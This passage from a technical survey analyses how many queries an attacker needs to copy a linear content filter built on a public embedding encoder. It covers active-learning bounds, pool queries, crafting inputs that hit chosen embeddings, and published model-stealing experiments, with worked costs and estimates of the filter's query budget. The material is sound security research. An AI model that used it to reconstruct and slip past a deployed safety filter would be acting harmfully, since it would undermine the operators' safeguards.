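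The order of pairing now matters. Suppose the learner pairs the coordinates like players in a knockout tournament, so that 768 directions become 384, then 192, and so on. The planes in any one round are perpendicular to one another, so their values of ℓⱼ² add up to at most 1. There are ten rounds, and therefore

sin θ ≤ √10 × sin δ,

where δ is the largest error in any plane. If the learner adds one coordinate at a time instead, nearly all of w could lie in every plane, and the factor rises to √767.

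With δ = π/1,024, the final error is at most 0.0097 radians. The learner first sends 768 queries to find the sign of each weight, which limits the angle in every plane to a quarter circle. Directions found in earlier rounds need no further sign queries, because w always has a positive component along them. Eight bisections in each plane then reach the required precision, for a total of

768 + 767 × 8 = 6,904 queries.

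This is 35% above the counting bound, and the guarantee holds for every homogeneous classifier if the answers contain no noise. The learner can also work on all the planes in a round at the same time, so an attacker could send the queries in 81 batches. Most of the early batches would contain hundreds of queries.

### Bisecting a simplex

A third algorithm, from *Learning Halfspaces With Membership Queries* (Kelner, 2020), keeps an exact description of the version space that stays simple. It scales the weight vectors so that the absolute values of their entries sum to 1. After d queries have revealed the signs of the weights, the candidates form a simplex with d corners, which is a triangle when d = 3 and a tetrahedron when d = 4.

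The learner then finds the simplex's longest edge and chooses a query whose plane passes through that edge's midpoint and all the corners not on the edge. Each half is again a simplex with d corners. Always cutting the longest edge prevents the set from staying long as its volume shrinks. Kelner uses an existing theorem that the longest edge shrinks by a factor of at least √3/2 with every d bisections. Kelner concludes that the method takes on the order of d(log d + log(1/ε)) queries when inputs are spread evenly over the sphere, where ε is the disagreement.

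Kelner presents this as the first membership-query algorithm for halfspaces with a guaranteed query count, although Chen and colleagues had published theirs four years earlier. The constants are also much larger, and the proof requires about 49,000 queries for the filter.

| Method | Queries for d = 768 and θ = 0.01 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any method | 5,097 | Proof |
| Dimension coupling, knockout pairing | 6,904 | Proof, from the formula for sin²θ |
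| Cutting an ellipsoid's longest direction | about 7,070 | Formula fitted to experiments with d ≤ 75 |
| Dimension coupling, any pairing | 16,107 | Proof by Chen and colleagues |
| Bisecting a simplex | about 49,000 | Proof by Kelner |

The proved query counts are enough for every weight vector, but a method may need far fewer queries on a typical one. For example, the simplex method clearly beat uncertainty sampling in Kelner's experiments.

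### Experiments on trained classifiers

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also ran the ellipsoid method on the datasets they used to test line search. On Digits (d = 64), it reached a vector error of 0.0001 after about 900 queries, only about 7% more than the counting bound's minimum of 839 for that precision.

On Breast Cancer, it reached the same precision after 400 queries. The documentation for scikit-learn's *load_breast_cancer* lists 30 features, which gives a bound of 387, or 400 if the classifier has an intercept.

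Both results are about a quarter below the 2d ln(1/error) formula, which predicts 1,179 queries for Digits and 553 for Breast Cancer. If the method came equally close to the bound at d = 768, it would copy the filter to within 0.01 after about 5,300 to 5,500 queries, but this estimate extrapolates a long way from two datasets. The bound also limits a learner's average performance over all directions, so a run on one particular classifier can finish early by luck.

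The stopping rule may also have helped. The experiments stopped when the copy came within the target distance of the true weights, which a real attacker couldn't check. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried stopping once the copy had stabilised over recent queries, and report comparable errors and query counts.

At an Amazon price of $0.0001 per query, copying the Digits classifier cost nine cents, and the 7,070 queries estimated for the filter would cost 71 cents. Every run finished in under two minutes, so computation wasn't an obstacle at these dimensions.

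The evidence on which of the two methods needs fewer queries is mixed. In noise-free tests with d = 25 and 50, Chen and colleagues found that dimension coupling reached smaller errors than the ellipsoid method and ran about a thousand times faster. But the slowdown factors that Chandrasekaran and colleagues give for line search imply that dimension coupling took about 717 queries on Digits (about eleven per plane) and 295 on Breast Cancer to reach an error of 0.01, compared with corresponding bounds of 420 and 194. Their implementation was designed for noisy answers, so it may have used more queries per plane than plain bisection needs.

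### Adding the intercept

As before, a learner can treat the content filter's intercept as an extra weight on a constant coordinate. It can then query a 769-dimensional point (v, c) by sending v/c.

A limit on vector length is a problem here. If (v, c) has length 1, the learner sends a vector of length √(1 − c²)/|c|, which grows without bound as c approaches zero. Dimension coupling uses queries with c equal to zero in every plane that doesn't involve the constant coordinate, and the learner has to approximate each of them with a very long vector.

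Suppose the service rejects any vector longer than an ordinary embedding, and the filter blocks 0.1% of Gaussian embeddings. Then even the longest vector the learner can send in a random direction is blocked only about once in a thousand tries. The intercept therefore determines nearly every label, and the learner can no longer infer the sign of w·v from the label "allowed".

The learner can avoid this problem by moving the origin to the boundary. Let p be a boundary point, so that w·p + b = 0. Then the score at p + y is

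w·(p + y) + b = w·y.

With p as the origin, the filter is a homogeneous classifier with the same weights. Only the direction of y affects the label, so the learner can make y as short as the limit requires and use any of the algorithms above in 768 dimensions. Once it has w, it can compute the intercept as −w·p.

Finding p takes a line search between one blocked and one allowed vector. The search has to be precise because an error in p shifts every later answer. If the steps y are a twentieth as long as the distance between the two starting vectors, twenty bisections keep the added angular error in dimension coupling below 0.0003 radians. The Gaussian example leaves room for such steps because the crossing point between a typical blocked and a typical allowed embedding is at about 92% of the maximum allowed length.

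Including this search, copying the filter would take about 6,924 queries once the attacker has a first example of each label. If the boundary only just enters the permitted region, the length limit matters more because the steps must be shorter and p must be more precise. Making the steps a thousand times shorter adds only ten bisections, as long as the service can distinguish vectors that close together.

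If the service accepts only vectors of length exactly 1, the learner can't query p + y but can take small steps along the sphere instead. Over short distances, the labels again behave like those of a homogeneous classifier, now in 767 dimensions. They don't reveal w's component along p, but one more boundary point elsewhere on the sphere determines it.

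## Choosing queries from a fixed pool of real inputs

Dimension coupling can copy the filter with about 6,900 queries because the learner can place each query where it is needed. An attacker limited to a pool of 100,000 prompts can compute every embedding in advance and pick the most useful prompts, but the pool may contain no prompt near the vector that would halve the remaining candidates. The number of extra queries this restriction adds depends mainly on whether the boundary passes through the middle of the pool.

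### Querying near the current boundary

A pool works best when the classifier is homogeneous and the embeddings follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The boundary then passes through the centre of the data. For this case, Balcan, Broder and Zhang (2007), in *Margin Based Active Learning*, proposed querying only inputs close to the boundary of the learner's current copy. After labelling some random inputs, the learner repeats four steps:

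1. Fit a weight vector w′ of length 1 that agrees with every label so far.
2. Go through the unlabelled inputs and skip each z for which |w′·z| is above a cut-off.
3. Query the others until there are enough new labels, on the order of d.
4. Halve the cut-off.

Suppose the embeddings are Gaussian and the copy has an angular error of 0.1 radians. The copy disagrees with the original on 3.2% of inputs, or about one random query in 31. A cut-off of 0.2 selects a band around the copy's boundary that contains 16% of the inputs but 98% of the disagreements, so the copy is wrong on about one input in five inside the band. When the error falls to 0.01 and the cut-off to 0.02, the copy is still wrong on a fifth of the inputs in the band, but on only one random input in 314.

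Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved that the method works for every isotropic log-concave distribution. They showed that two classifiers at angle α rarely disagree outside a band whose width is proportional to α, so the learner can ignore inputs outside it. On the order of d labels inside the band are enough to ensure that any classifier consistent with them misclassifies at most a small, fixed share of the inputs there. The band's share of all inputs is also proportional to α, so these mistakes add only a small fraction of α to the overall error rate. With the right constants, the total error from inside and outside the band is at most half the previous limit.

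Each round thus halves the guaranteed error, and the total is on the order of d log(1/ε) labels, where ε is the permitted disagreement. Balcan and Long prove a lower bound of the same order. They don't specify the constants, so we can't use the theorem to calculate a number of labels for the filter, but the counting bound shows that each halving of the error takes at least 767 answers.

The method also needs a large supply of unlabelled inputs, on the order of d/ε. In a pool of 100,000 Gaussian embeddings, about 1,600 (roughly two per dimension) lie in the band when the angular error is 0.01, and only 160 do when it is 0.001. The pool's size therefore limits how precise the copy can be, however many queries the service allows.

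The learner can correct for unequal variances by measuring them on the pool and rescaling the coordinates. An off-centre boundary is a more serious problem. Adding a constant coordinate makes the filter homogeneous, but the extended embeddings no longer have mean zero, so the theorem doesn't apply. In *Active Learning of Halfspaces under a Margin Assumption*, Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2011) also argue that real data rarely resemble the uniform distributions that most such results assume. They assume instead that a wide margin separates the classes.

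### Points on a convex curve

Without assumptions about the data, a pool can be almost useless to the learner. One example is Dasgupta's circle, which showed how long a rare label can take to find. If 1,000 pool points are spaced evenly around the circle and each of 1,000 candidate lines cuts off a different point, the learner needs about 500 pool queries on average and 999 in the worst case. The same problem arises on any convex curve, because a line can separate any one point from the rest.

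A learner who can query vectors off the circle needs far fewer queries. A vector 10% longer than the circle's radius lies on the blocked side of about 137 of the lines. Eight such vectors cover the whole circle, so the learner needs at most eight queries to find the group containing the right line and eight more to identify that line. If the vectors are much longer, each lies on the blocked side of half the lines, and ten queries are enough. Doubling the number of points adds one query to this search but up to 1,000 to the search within the pool.

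Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, credit the lower bound to a 2004 paper by Dasgupta and point out that it holds for any distinct points on the circle, even points packed into a tiny arc. The lines that separate each point from the rest then have nearly the same direction, so a learner who knows w almost exactly still has to query the points one by one.

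Knowing a short list of possible directions for w is more useful than knowing its direction approximately. Black and colleagues prove that if w is one of D known directions, the learner can label all n pool points with on the order of D + log n queries from the pool. Each direction orders the points differently, and in the correct order the labels change only once. A separate binary search in each order would take about D log n queries. Their algorithm instead picks queries that advance all the searches together or rule out a direction.

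Suppose a service took its weight vector from one of 50 published classifiers and kept only the choice and the intercept secret. With a pool of 100,000 prompts, a separate search for each classifier would take about 850 queries in total. The theorem's bound is a constant multiple of D + log₂ n, which is about 67 here.

### The star number

The circle is an extreme case for the star number, a property defined in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014). A set of points forms a star around a reference classifier h₀ if, for each point, some classifier in the class disagrees with h₀ on that point and on none of the others. The star number is the size of the largest possible star.

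For thresholds on a line, the star number is 2. One point on each side of the threshold forms a star, because moving the threshold slightly can change either label alone. A third point would share a side with one of them, and no threshold can change the label of the farther point without also changing the nearer one. For linear classifiers in two or more dimensions, the star number is infinite, because the reference classifier can allow every point on a circle and, for each point, another linear classifier can block only that point.

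Hanneke and Yang use the star number to bound the labels a pool learner needs under the least favourable distribution of inputs. If the star number is finite, the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε). If it is infinite, the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε labels. This doesn't contradict Balcan and Long's result, which assumes a favourable distribution. A zero intercept alone wouldn't guarantee logarithmic growth, because homogeneous classifiers can also cut off the circle's points one at a time if the circle lies in three dimensions at height 1.

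For the filter, these bounds are far apart. When ε = 0.001, the lower bound is on the order of 1,000 labels, which is below the lower bound from the counting argument. The upper bound, on the order of (d/ε) log(1/ε), is about five million. The star number determines how the number of labels grows with precision, but not whether the pool learner also needs a factor of d more labels.

### Rare labels in a Gaussian pool

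Diakonikolas and colleagues show that for Gaussian embeddings the learner does have to pay most of that factor. Suppose the pool contains m random embeddings and the rarer label has share p. For any pool learner that makes fewer than about

d/(p log m)

queries, up to further logarithmic factors, there is a classifier that it fails to copy. With probability at least 2/3, its copy disagrees with that classifier on more than p/2 of inputs. A chosen-point learner pays the 1/p search cost only once, but a pool learner has to keep searching.

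The angle between two random vectors in 768 dimensions typically differs from 90 degrees by only about two degrees, so a blocked prompt reveals little about which other prompts in the pool the filter blocks. The table illustrates this for a learner that averages its blocked examples and queries the prompt that lies farthest in that direction. It assumes p = 0.001, a pool of 100,000 prompts and a random sample of blocked examples.

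| Blocked examples known | Angle between their average and w | Chance that the filter blocks the chosen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.1% |
| 1 | 83° | 0.5% |
| 10 | 69° | 5% |
| 100 | 39° | 69% |

Once the learner has one example, even the best prompt in the pool has only a 0.5% chance of being another, so finding a second takes at least about 200 queries. A chosen-point learner avoids this search by slightly modifying the first example.

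The proof first shows that a good copy of the filter would make blocked prompts easy to find. If the copy disagrees with the filter on at most p/2 of inputs, the filter also blocks at least half of the prompts the copy blocks. The learner could then collect d blocked prompts with on the order of d more queries. So if collecting d blocked prompts takes many queries, making the copy must also take many.

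To show that the many "allowed" answers don't provide a shortcut, Diakonikolas and colleagues count the ways a search can succeed. A learner who makes r queries and wants k blocked prompts can succeed in at most "r choose k" ways, one for each choice of the queries that return "blocked". Each way requires the filter to block a particular set of k prompts. Because the prompts are nearly orthogonal, the probability of this is roughly pᵏ when w points in a random direction.

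Suppose p = 0.001 and k = 2. Then 500 queries contain 124,750 pairs, and the filter blocks both prompts in a given pair with probability about one in a million, so the chance of finding two blocked prompts is at most about 12%. In general, r must be at least k/p, up to logarithmic factors. The argument works as long as every set of k prompts in the pool is nearly orthogonal, which holds for k up to about d/log m. Substituting this largest k into k/p gives the theorem.

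A larger pool lowers the bound only through log m, so going from 100,000 prompts to ten billion halves it. Removing the factor of d would require a pool that grows exponentially with d. Such a pool would contain a point near almost any vector the learner might want, so the learner could in effect choose points freely. In 768 dimensions, a pool needs more than 10¹¹⁵ Gaussian embeddings before the learner can expect to find one within 45 degrees of a given vector.

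An owner shouldn't use d/(p log m) as a query limit, though. For p = 0.001 and m = 100,000 it is about 67,000, but the theorem leaves out large factors. The proof covers sets of about d/(t⁴ log m) prompts, where t is the boundary's distance from the mean in standard deviations. Here t = 3.09, so if the unspecified constant is 1, the sets contain less than one prompt and the proof gives no guarantee. The table also suggests that the learner needs fewer queries than the formula gives, because the search becomes easy long before the learner has 768 blocked examples.

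An attacker who already has a hundred representative blocked prompts starts at the last row of the table. Real embeddings probably help the attacker too, because encoders tend to cluster similar sentences, while a Gaussian pool has no such clusters. For example, a blocked prompt about explosives is likely to have neighbours in the pool that the filter also blocks.

### Labelling the pool from outside

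A learner who can also query vectors outside the pool never has to query most of the pool's points, however those points are arranged. *Point Location and Active Learning* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner who may query any vector and wants the correct label of every point in a finite set. Geometers call this point location. Each point in the pool defines a plane in the space of weight vectors. These planes divide the space into cells, and finding all the labels means locating the cell that contains w.

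A hyperplane can divide 100,000 points in general position in about 2^6,500 ways when d = 768, so labelling them all takes at least about 6,500 queries. In general, the minimum is on the order of d log n for n points. The best earlier method needed on the order of d² log n, up to factors of log d. Hopkins and colleagues reduced this to

d log²(d) log(n/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability of a mistake. Their result covers classifiers with an intercept and works for any set of points, including points on a circle.

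The method first measures the weights approximately, much as line search does. This determines the label of every pool point whose score is large compared with the measurement error. The labels of points with scores near zero are still undetermined, and measuring all d weights more finely for each group of these points would take too many queries.

To reduce the number of measurements, the learner changes coordinates so that the pool spreads about equally in every direction. This change doesn't affect the labels. Hopkins and colleagues show that, for some k between 1 and d, about k/d of the points then have large scores that depend mainly on around k directions. The learner measures only those directions. This takes on the order of eight queries and labels about 1% of the pool if k = 8, or on the order of 768 queries to label a constant share if k = 768. Apart from logarithmic factors, the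 number of queries is proportional to the number of points labelled. The learner then repeats the procedure on the remaining points.

A learner can get a copy with small disagreement ε by labelling a large random sample in this way and fitting a classifier to it. This takes on the order of d log²(d) log(d/(εδ)) queries under any distribution of inputs. A learner who can query only the pool needs at least on the order of 1/ε queries in the worst case.

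The formula doesn't give a practical number of queries for the filter. With a constant of 1, natural logarithms and δ = 0.01, it gives about 550,000 queries for a pool of 100,000 prompts, so sending every prompt would take fewer. For a billion prompts it gives only about 860,000. An attacker who can tolerate some wrong labels near the boundary would do better to copy w by dimension coupling and use the copy to label the pool.

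Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, give a much simpler argument for the plane that uses only the fact that each side of a line is convex. Any m points in the plane have a centrepoint c, a point such that every half-plane containing c holds at least a third of them. The learner picks coordinates that place the points in a square centred on c and queries the square's four corners.

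- If three corners have the same label, the triangle between them has that label too. It covers half the square and contains c, so this settles at least m/3 points.
- Otherwise, two neighbouring corners have one label and the opposite two have the other. Suppose these are the top and bottom pairs. The learner queries c and the midpoints of the left and right sides. Because c lies between the midpoints, at least one of them has the same label as c. Together with the corners, this settles a whole quarter of the square. With well-chosen axes, that takes care of at least m/12 points.

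Seven queries therefore always determine the labels of at least a twelfth of the remaining points. Repeating this labels 100,000 points, however they are arranged, with at most about 930 queries. Wang and Dughmi don't know whether the argument extends to higher dimensions.

### What decides the rate for chosen points

Linear classifiers have an infinite star number, but a learner that can query any point it chooses can still copy them with a number of queries that grows only as log(1/ε). Some other property must therefore determine which classifiers such a learner can copy this quickly. Wang and Dughmi examine two candidates.

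The first comes from teaching. A teacher who knows the classifier wants to reveal as few labels as possible while still determining the label of every pool point. If the teacher may use only pool points, the number of labels needed in the worst case is the star number or the size of the pool, whichever is smaller. Wang and Dughmi let the teacher use any point. The number then stays finite for linear classifiers, as it should, but grows with the pool for intervals on a line, which are hard to learn even with chosen points.

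But they also construct a class that is easy to teach and hard to learn. Each classifier's boundary is a flat line with one triangular bump. In the kth group, the bump has k possible positions, and each of the k·2ᵏ classifiers has a slightly different baseline height. The teacher needs to reveal only the labels of two points, one just above the baseline and one just below, because no other classifier in the class fits both.

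A learner doesn't know where the baseline is. Finding it by binary search takes about log₂(k·2ᵏ) queries, which is more than k. For k = 4, there are 64 classifiers and the search takes six queries. Checking the bump's possible positions one at a time takes up to k queries. Wang and Dughmi prove that mixing the two strategies reduces the number of queries by at most a constant factor. If the real inputs are the k possible peaks, a copy with the bump in the wrong place has an error of at least 1/k. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to 1/ε, even though teaching never takes more than two labels.

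Their second candidate is the number of queries needed to halve the possible labellings of a pool, whatever the learner already knows. If a fixed number is enough for pools of every size, the learner can label m points with on the order of log m queries by halving repeatedly. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that the converse also holds for infinite classes, so that for any class learnable at this rate, a fixed number of queries is enough to halve the possible labellings.

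So far this has been proved only for classes where the learner needs at most log₂ m + B queries for some constant B. For these classes, 2^(B+2) − 1 queries are enough to halve the number of labellings. The proof doesn't cover a learner who needs, for example, 2 log₂ m queries.

They also show that a sequence of finite classes can behave differently. In the nth class, the learner must first find which of n groups contains the classifier, then read n binary digits that identify it within the group. This takes at most 2n queries, which is logarithmic in the number of classifiers, n·2ⁿ. But halving the candidates at the start takes at least n/2 queries, because each early query typically rules out only one group. No infinite class with this behaviour is known. The result of Hopkins and colleagues establishes the logarithmic rate for linear classifiers whether or not the conjecture is true.

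## Reaching chosen embeddings with real images and text

Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a query at a chosen embedding is sound only if some real input produces that embedding, a condition Tramèr and colleagues had not addressed. The methods with the lowest query counts, such as dimension coupling, all rely on being able to query any vector. Those counts may not apply to an attacker who can send the content filter only text.

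Suppose a learner in two dimensions wants the label of (0, 1), but the closest input it can find has the embedding (0.1, 0.995). If the secret weight vector is (1, −0.05) and the intercept is zero, the filter allows (0, 1) and blocks (0.1, 0.995). A learner who records "blocked" for (0, 1) rules out every classifier with a negative second weight, including the right one. Because the encoder is public, the learner can avoid this mistake by computing the embedding it reached and recording the label for that, although this label is less informative than the one it wanted.

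### Which embeddings are reachable

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) does this with bge-m3, a public text encoder whose embeddings have 1,024 numbers. *AgriPath* (2026) does it with two public image encoders before training a single linear layer to recognise crop diseases. The reachable embeddings therefore all lie on a sphere, which rules out using long vectors to find a rare label quickly.

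The number of possible inputs also limits which embeddings a learner can reach. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each with 256 levels, so there are 2^1,204,224 such images. But if an encoder's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are at most 2^312 texts of 20 tokens. By the earlier covering argument, it takes about 2^2,551 points to come within 0.1 radians of every direction in 768 dimensions. Texts of a fixed length need at least 164 tokens to do that, and at least 327 to come within 0.01 radians. Short prompts therefore can't come this close to nearly all directions, whatever the encoder.

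Even with enough inputs, the embeddings may be poorly spread. An encoder trained on ordinary images or sentences may put most of the variation into a few dozen directions and very little into the rest. A learner who sends real inputs then learns little about the weights in the low-variance directions. As in the earlier example of unequal variances, a copy can get those weights wrong and still agree with the filter on ordinary prompts.

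Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found a related effect in tabular, medical-imaging and language tasks. Many copies matched the original model about equally well but varied considerably on other measures, such as fairness across groups.

### How closely an input can match a target

With a public image encoder, a learner can calculate how each pixel affects the embedding and adjust the image step by step towards a target embedding. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that this works well for randomly chosen pairs of images from different classes. In medical imaging, *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?* (2025) reports that, with one type of encoder, matching succeeded for an average of 75.88% of images. Classification accuracy on the altered images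 fell to an average of 5.78%.

Whole-number pixel values are a mild restriction. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They altered one image so that the model's internal representation of it resembled that of a second image at every position. They counted a success only if the model named the second image's object, confirmed its presence and denied the first one's. Changing each pixel value by at most 4 of its 255 steps succeeded for 38.2% of image pairs, and allowing 16 steps raised this to 72%. For video, a single step was enough in 35.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues set these limits to keep the changes hard to see. An attacker copying a classifier doesn't need to hide the changes, so they could alter the pixels much more.

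These success rates don't give the angle between the embedding reached and the target. *DeepSeek on a Trip* (2025) uses a more direct criterion. It adjusts an image until both its distance from the target embedding and its cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) pass set thresholds. A cosine of 0.99 allows an error of 8.1 degrees, and keeping the error within 0.01 radians requires a cosine of at least 0.99995.

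The learner can't make small adjustments to text. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) describes a method for writing passages that a search engine will rank highly for chosen queries. The ideal embedding is easy to compute from an average of the queries' embeddings, but finding a text that comes close to it is hard. The method starts from arbitrary text and repeatedly replaces tokens, discarding lists of tokens that change when converted to text and back. A passage ranks highly if it is closer to the query than competing passages are, so a high rank doesn't show that a text can match a chosen vector precisely.

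As with pool queries, a useful query has to lie near the boundary of the learner's current copy. This constrains only one number, the copy's score, rather than all 768 coordinates of a chosen embedding, and the learner can check it without querying the service. The query must also differ enough from earlier ones to reveal something new about the weights.

### Boundary points on a path between two inputs

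A learner can also locate the boundary without aiming at any particular embedding. Suppose the service runs an image filter with a 768-dimensional public encoder, and the learner has one blocked image and one allowed image. The learner makes a sequence of images that gradually changes one into the other, then bisects the sequence as in line search. The embeddings may follow a curved path and cross the boundary several times, but the bisection still narrows to one crossing.

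The learner knows the embedding at the crossing, so each path gives one approximate linear equation in w and b, however curved the path was, and 768 independent equations fix the boundary. With 20 bisections per path, the total is

768 × 20 = 15,360 queries.

This is about three times the counting bound of 5,097 queries for an angular error of 0.01, and a little over twice the 6,904 queries that dimension coupling needs with freely chosen vectors.

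The paths also need starting points with known labels. Connecting each of 28 blocked images to each of 28 allowed ones would give 784 paths. But if the embeddings move in roughly straight lines, every crossing lies in the flat space spanned by the 56 starting embeddings, which has at most 55 dimensions, so the equations would leave most of the weights undetermined. Using one blocked image and 768 allowed ones can avoid this problem, and labelling them raises the total to 16,129 queries.

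The sequence of images also matters, because pixel values are whole numbers. If the learner blends two images evenly and rounds the result, many pixels change at once. A pixel whose value differs by m between the two images changes at the blend fractions 1/(2m), 3/(2m), 5/(2m) and so on. Since m is at most 255, there are only about 26,000 distinct fractions, so after 15 bisections no new images are left between the two ends.

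Changing one pixel value by one step at a time gives a much longer sequence. If the two images differ by 60 steps per value on average, the sequence contains about nine million images. Twenty bisections narrow these down to about nine, so a learner who prepares the sequence can use all 20.

### How small errors grow

A small error in each boundary point can become a large error in the weights if the points are close together. For example, a two-dimensional classifier with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 has the horizontal axis as its boundary. Suppose the learner measures two points to determine this line, each with an error of 0.01 in its height, and sets the second weight to 1 to fix the scale.

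If the points are far apart, at (−1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), the equations are

- −w₁ + b = −0.01
- w₁ + b = 0.01

and the solution is w₁ = 0.01 and b = 0. The copy's weight vector is off by 0.6 degrees.

If the points are close together, at (0.9, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), the equations are

- 0.9w₁ + b = −0.01
- w₁ + b = 0.01

and the solution is w₁ = 0.2 and b = −0.19. The measurements are as accurate as before, but the copy is now off by 11.3 degrees. The left sides of these equations are nearly the same, so the learner has to find w₁ from a small difference between two inaccurate numbers. Five more bisections per path would make up for the twentyfold increase in error.

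In 768 dimensions some combination of the equations is nearly always close to redundant, even when the boundary points are well spread. Suppose the points are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction along the boundary, and each equation has an independent error of typical size σ. Results for random matrices show that solving exactly 768 equations typically gives an error of about 41σ in the weight vector, when w has length 1. A learner who collects n equations and finds the best fit by least squares instead gets an error of about

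σ √(768/(n − 769)).

The error is about 3σ with 845 equations, a tenth more than the minimum of 768, and about σ with 1,536. The first 77 extra paths reduce the error thirteenfold and take 1,540 queries. Bisecting all 768 paths four more times would reduce it sixteenfold but take 3,072 queries.

Under these assumptions, the learner needs fewer than 20 bisections per path. If the score changes by two standard deviations along a path, eight bisections leave a typical error of about 0.002 in each equation. With 845 paths, the learner reaches an angular error of about 0.007 using 6,760 queries, plus those used to label the starting images. The other 12 bisections per path are a reserve in case the embeddings are unevenly spread or crossings are close together.

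If blocked inputs are rare and every path starts from the same one, the crossings bunch together near its embedding. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the filter blocks 0.1% of inputs, a typical blocked embedding lies 0.28 standard deviations beyond the boundary, while the mean lies 3.09 standard deviations on the other side. A straight path from such an embedding to a random allowed one crosses the boundary after about 8% of its length. The crossings therefore have about a twelfth of their usual spread, and the errors grow twelvefold. Four more bisections on each of the 768 paths, or 3,072 more queries, compensate for this.

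Bisection can't correct errors in the embeddings. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* runs its encoder in 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three decimal digits. If a service does the same and the learner uses higher precision, their embeddings for the same input differ slightly. Rounding only the final embedding would shift the score by around 0.0002 in the Gaussian example. After about 12 bisections, this shift is larger than the remaining uncertainty on the path, so further bisections hardly improve the equation.

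### Text has no halfway points

A learner can turn one prompt into another by replacing one word at a time. If an allowed prompt and a blocked one each have 20 words, five queries are enough to find two versions that differ by one word and have different labels. The boundary lies somewhere between their embeddings, but the learner can't bisect any further because the path has no text between them.

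If the scores of the two neighbours typically differ by 0.3 standard deviations, taking the midpoint as the boundary point gives a typical error of 0.09 in each equation. With 1,536 paths and the same idealised spread as before, the copy is off by about 5 degrees. This error falls roughly with the square root of the number of equations, so a learner using least squares would need about 58,400 paths and 292,000 queries to reach 0.01 radians. With images, four more bisections on each of the 1,536 paths would achieve the same improvement with 6,144 more queries.

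The learner can reduce the gap by trying synonyms or changes in punctuation and spelling, and computing the embeddings offline. This uses no queries, but there may be no text whose embedding falls where it is needed. The learner can also treat the two labels as inequalities instead of assuming that the midpoint lies on the boundary, which uses the answers more fully and avoids the slow averaging of least squares. The task then becomes choosing from a very large pool of texts, so the number of queries depends on how close their embeddings come to the boundary.

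### When the service returns probabilities

The Gecko experiments, published in August 2026, gave attackers more information than a label-only service would. Wei and colleagues attacked an image classifier that returned the probability of each of its 101 categories. They sent it images from ImageNet, a large public collection, and trained copies on the returned probabilities. They tried three ways of using the public parts, with these results after 6,400 queries.

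| How the attacker used the public parts | Copy's accuracy on the task |
|---|---|
| Started from the public backbone and retrained everything | 85.71% |
| Froze the backbone and trained the rest | 83.38% |
| Froze the whole public encoder, including its exact projection | 55.81% |

The original was 95.48% accurate. Reusing more of the encoder made the copy worse, which seems to contradict the idea that a public encoder makes extraction easier. Wei and colleagues explain that freezing parts of the copy prevents the attacker from optimising all of it, as full retraining allows.

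The number of unknowns helps explain the worst result. Gecko's encoder produced 104,000 features for each image, and the private predictor was a single linear layer, so comparing two categories involves 104,001 unknowns. Each query gives one equation. An attacker with the exact encoder could therefore solve for the predictor with 104,001 independent queries, but 6,400 queries give only one equation for every 16 unknowns. The content filter has 769 unknowns, so 6,400 queries with scores would be more than eight times as many as the attacker needs.

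The layer that the features come from also matters. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten categories, Wei and colleagues compared Gecko with a version that used about as many features but took them all from the encoder's final layer. With budgets of 200 to 5,000 queries, copies of the final-layer version were 19 to 27 percentage points more accurate than copies of Gecko. Final-layer features are probably more strongly correlated, so they behave like a smaller set. The content filter resembles this more vulnerable version.

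### When the service returns only labels

In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) attacked graph neural networks with a budget of 100 label-only queries. A graph neural network classifies the items in a network, such as papers linked by citations, from their features and connections. The attackers didn't have the original encoder, and in these tests they used one with random weights. They grouped its embeddings into 100 clusters, queried the item nearest the centre of each, and trained a one-layer classifier on the answers.

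| Dataset | Agreement, random queries | Agreement, cluster centres | Agreement, cluster centres and 10% flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 77.0% | 82.7% | 71.2% |
| CS | 74.5% | 79.2% | 71.5% |
| Physics | 87.8% | 92.7% | 84.1% |
| Photo | 87.8% | 89.8% | 78.0% |
| WikiCS | 71.4% | 73.6% | 73.4% |

The attackers' copy reached 92.7% agreement after 100 queries because items of the same class form clusters, so a rough boundary between clusters gives most items the right label. This agreement doesn't mean that they recovered the boundary precisely. For embeddings of 512 numbers, like these, the counting bound requires 129 answers to guarantee an angular error below 1 radian, even with two labels and the right encoder.

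The last column makes flipped labels look more harmful than they probably were. On Physics, agreement fell by 8.6 points, but the copy's accuracy fell only from 91.2% to 90.0%. One likely reason is that the researchers compared the copy with the service's flipped answers, so even a perfect copy would agree only 90% of the time. Dividing the 84.1% agreement by 0.9 to correct for this gives 93.4%, about the same as without flips. The same correction brings CS back to its original level and recovers most of the loss on Reddit and Photo, though it doesn't fit WikiCS.

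The attackers also tried only ten queries on three citation networks, this time with an encoder they had trained on the unlabelled data. With an average of 10% of the labels flipped, agreement was between 58% and 63%.

Raj and Varma (2025) ran the test closest to the content filter in *Examining the Threat Landscape*. They trained linear classifiers on frozen public image encoders, returned only the top label, and let the attacker send 5,000 random ImageNet images. When the original classifier used ViT-L/16, the attacker trained a linear classifier on the same type of encoder. The last column below gives the counting bound for an angular error of 0.1 radians, using the formula for several classes and a 1,024-number embedding.

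| Dataset | Classes | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Agreement | Minimum queries for θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.61% | 94.53% | 94.28% | about 9,200 |
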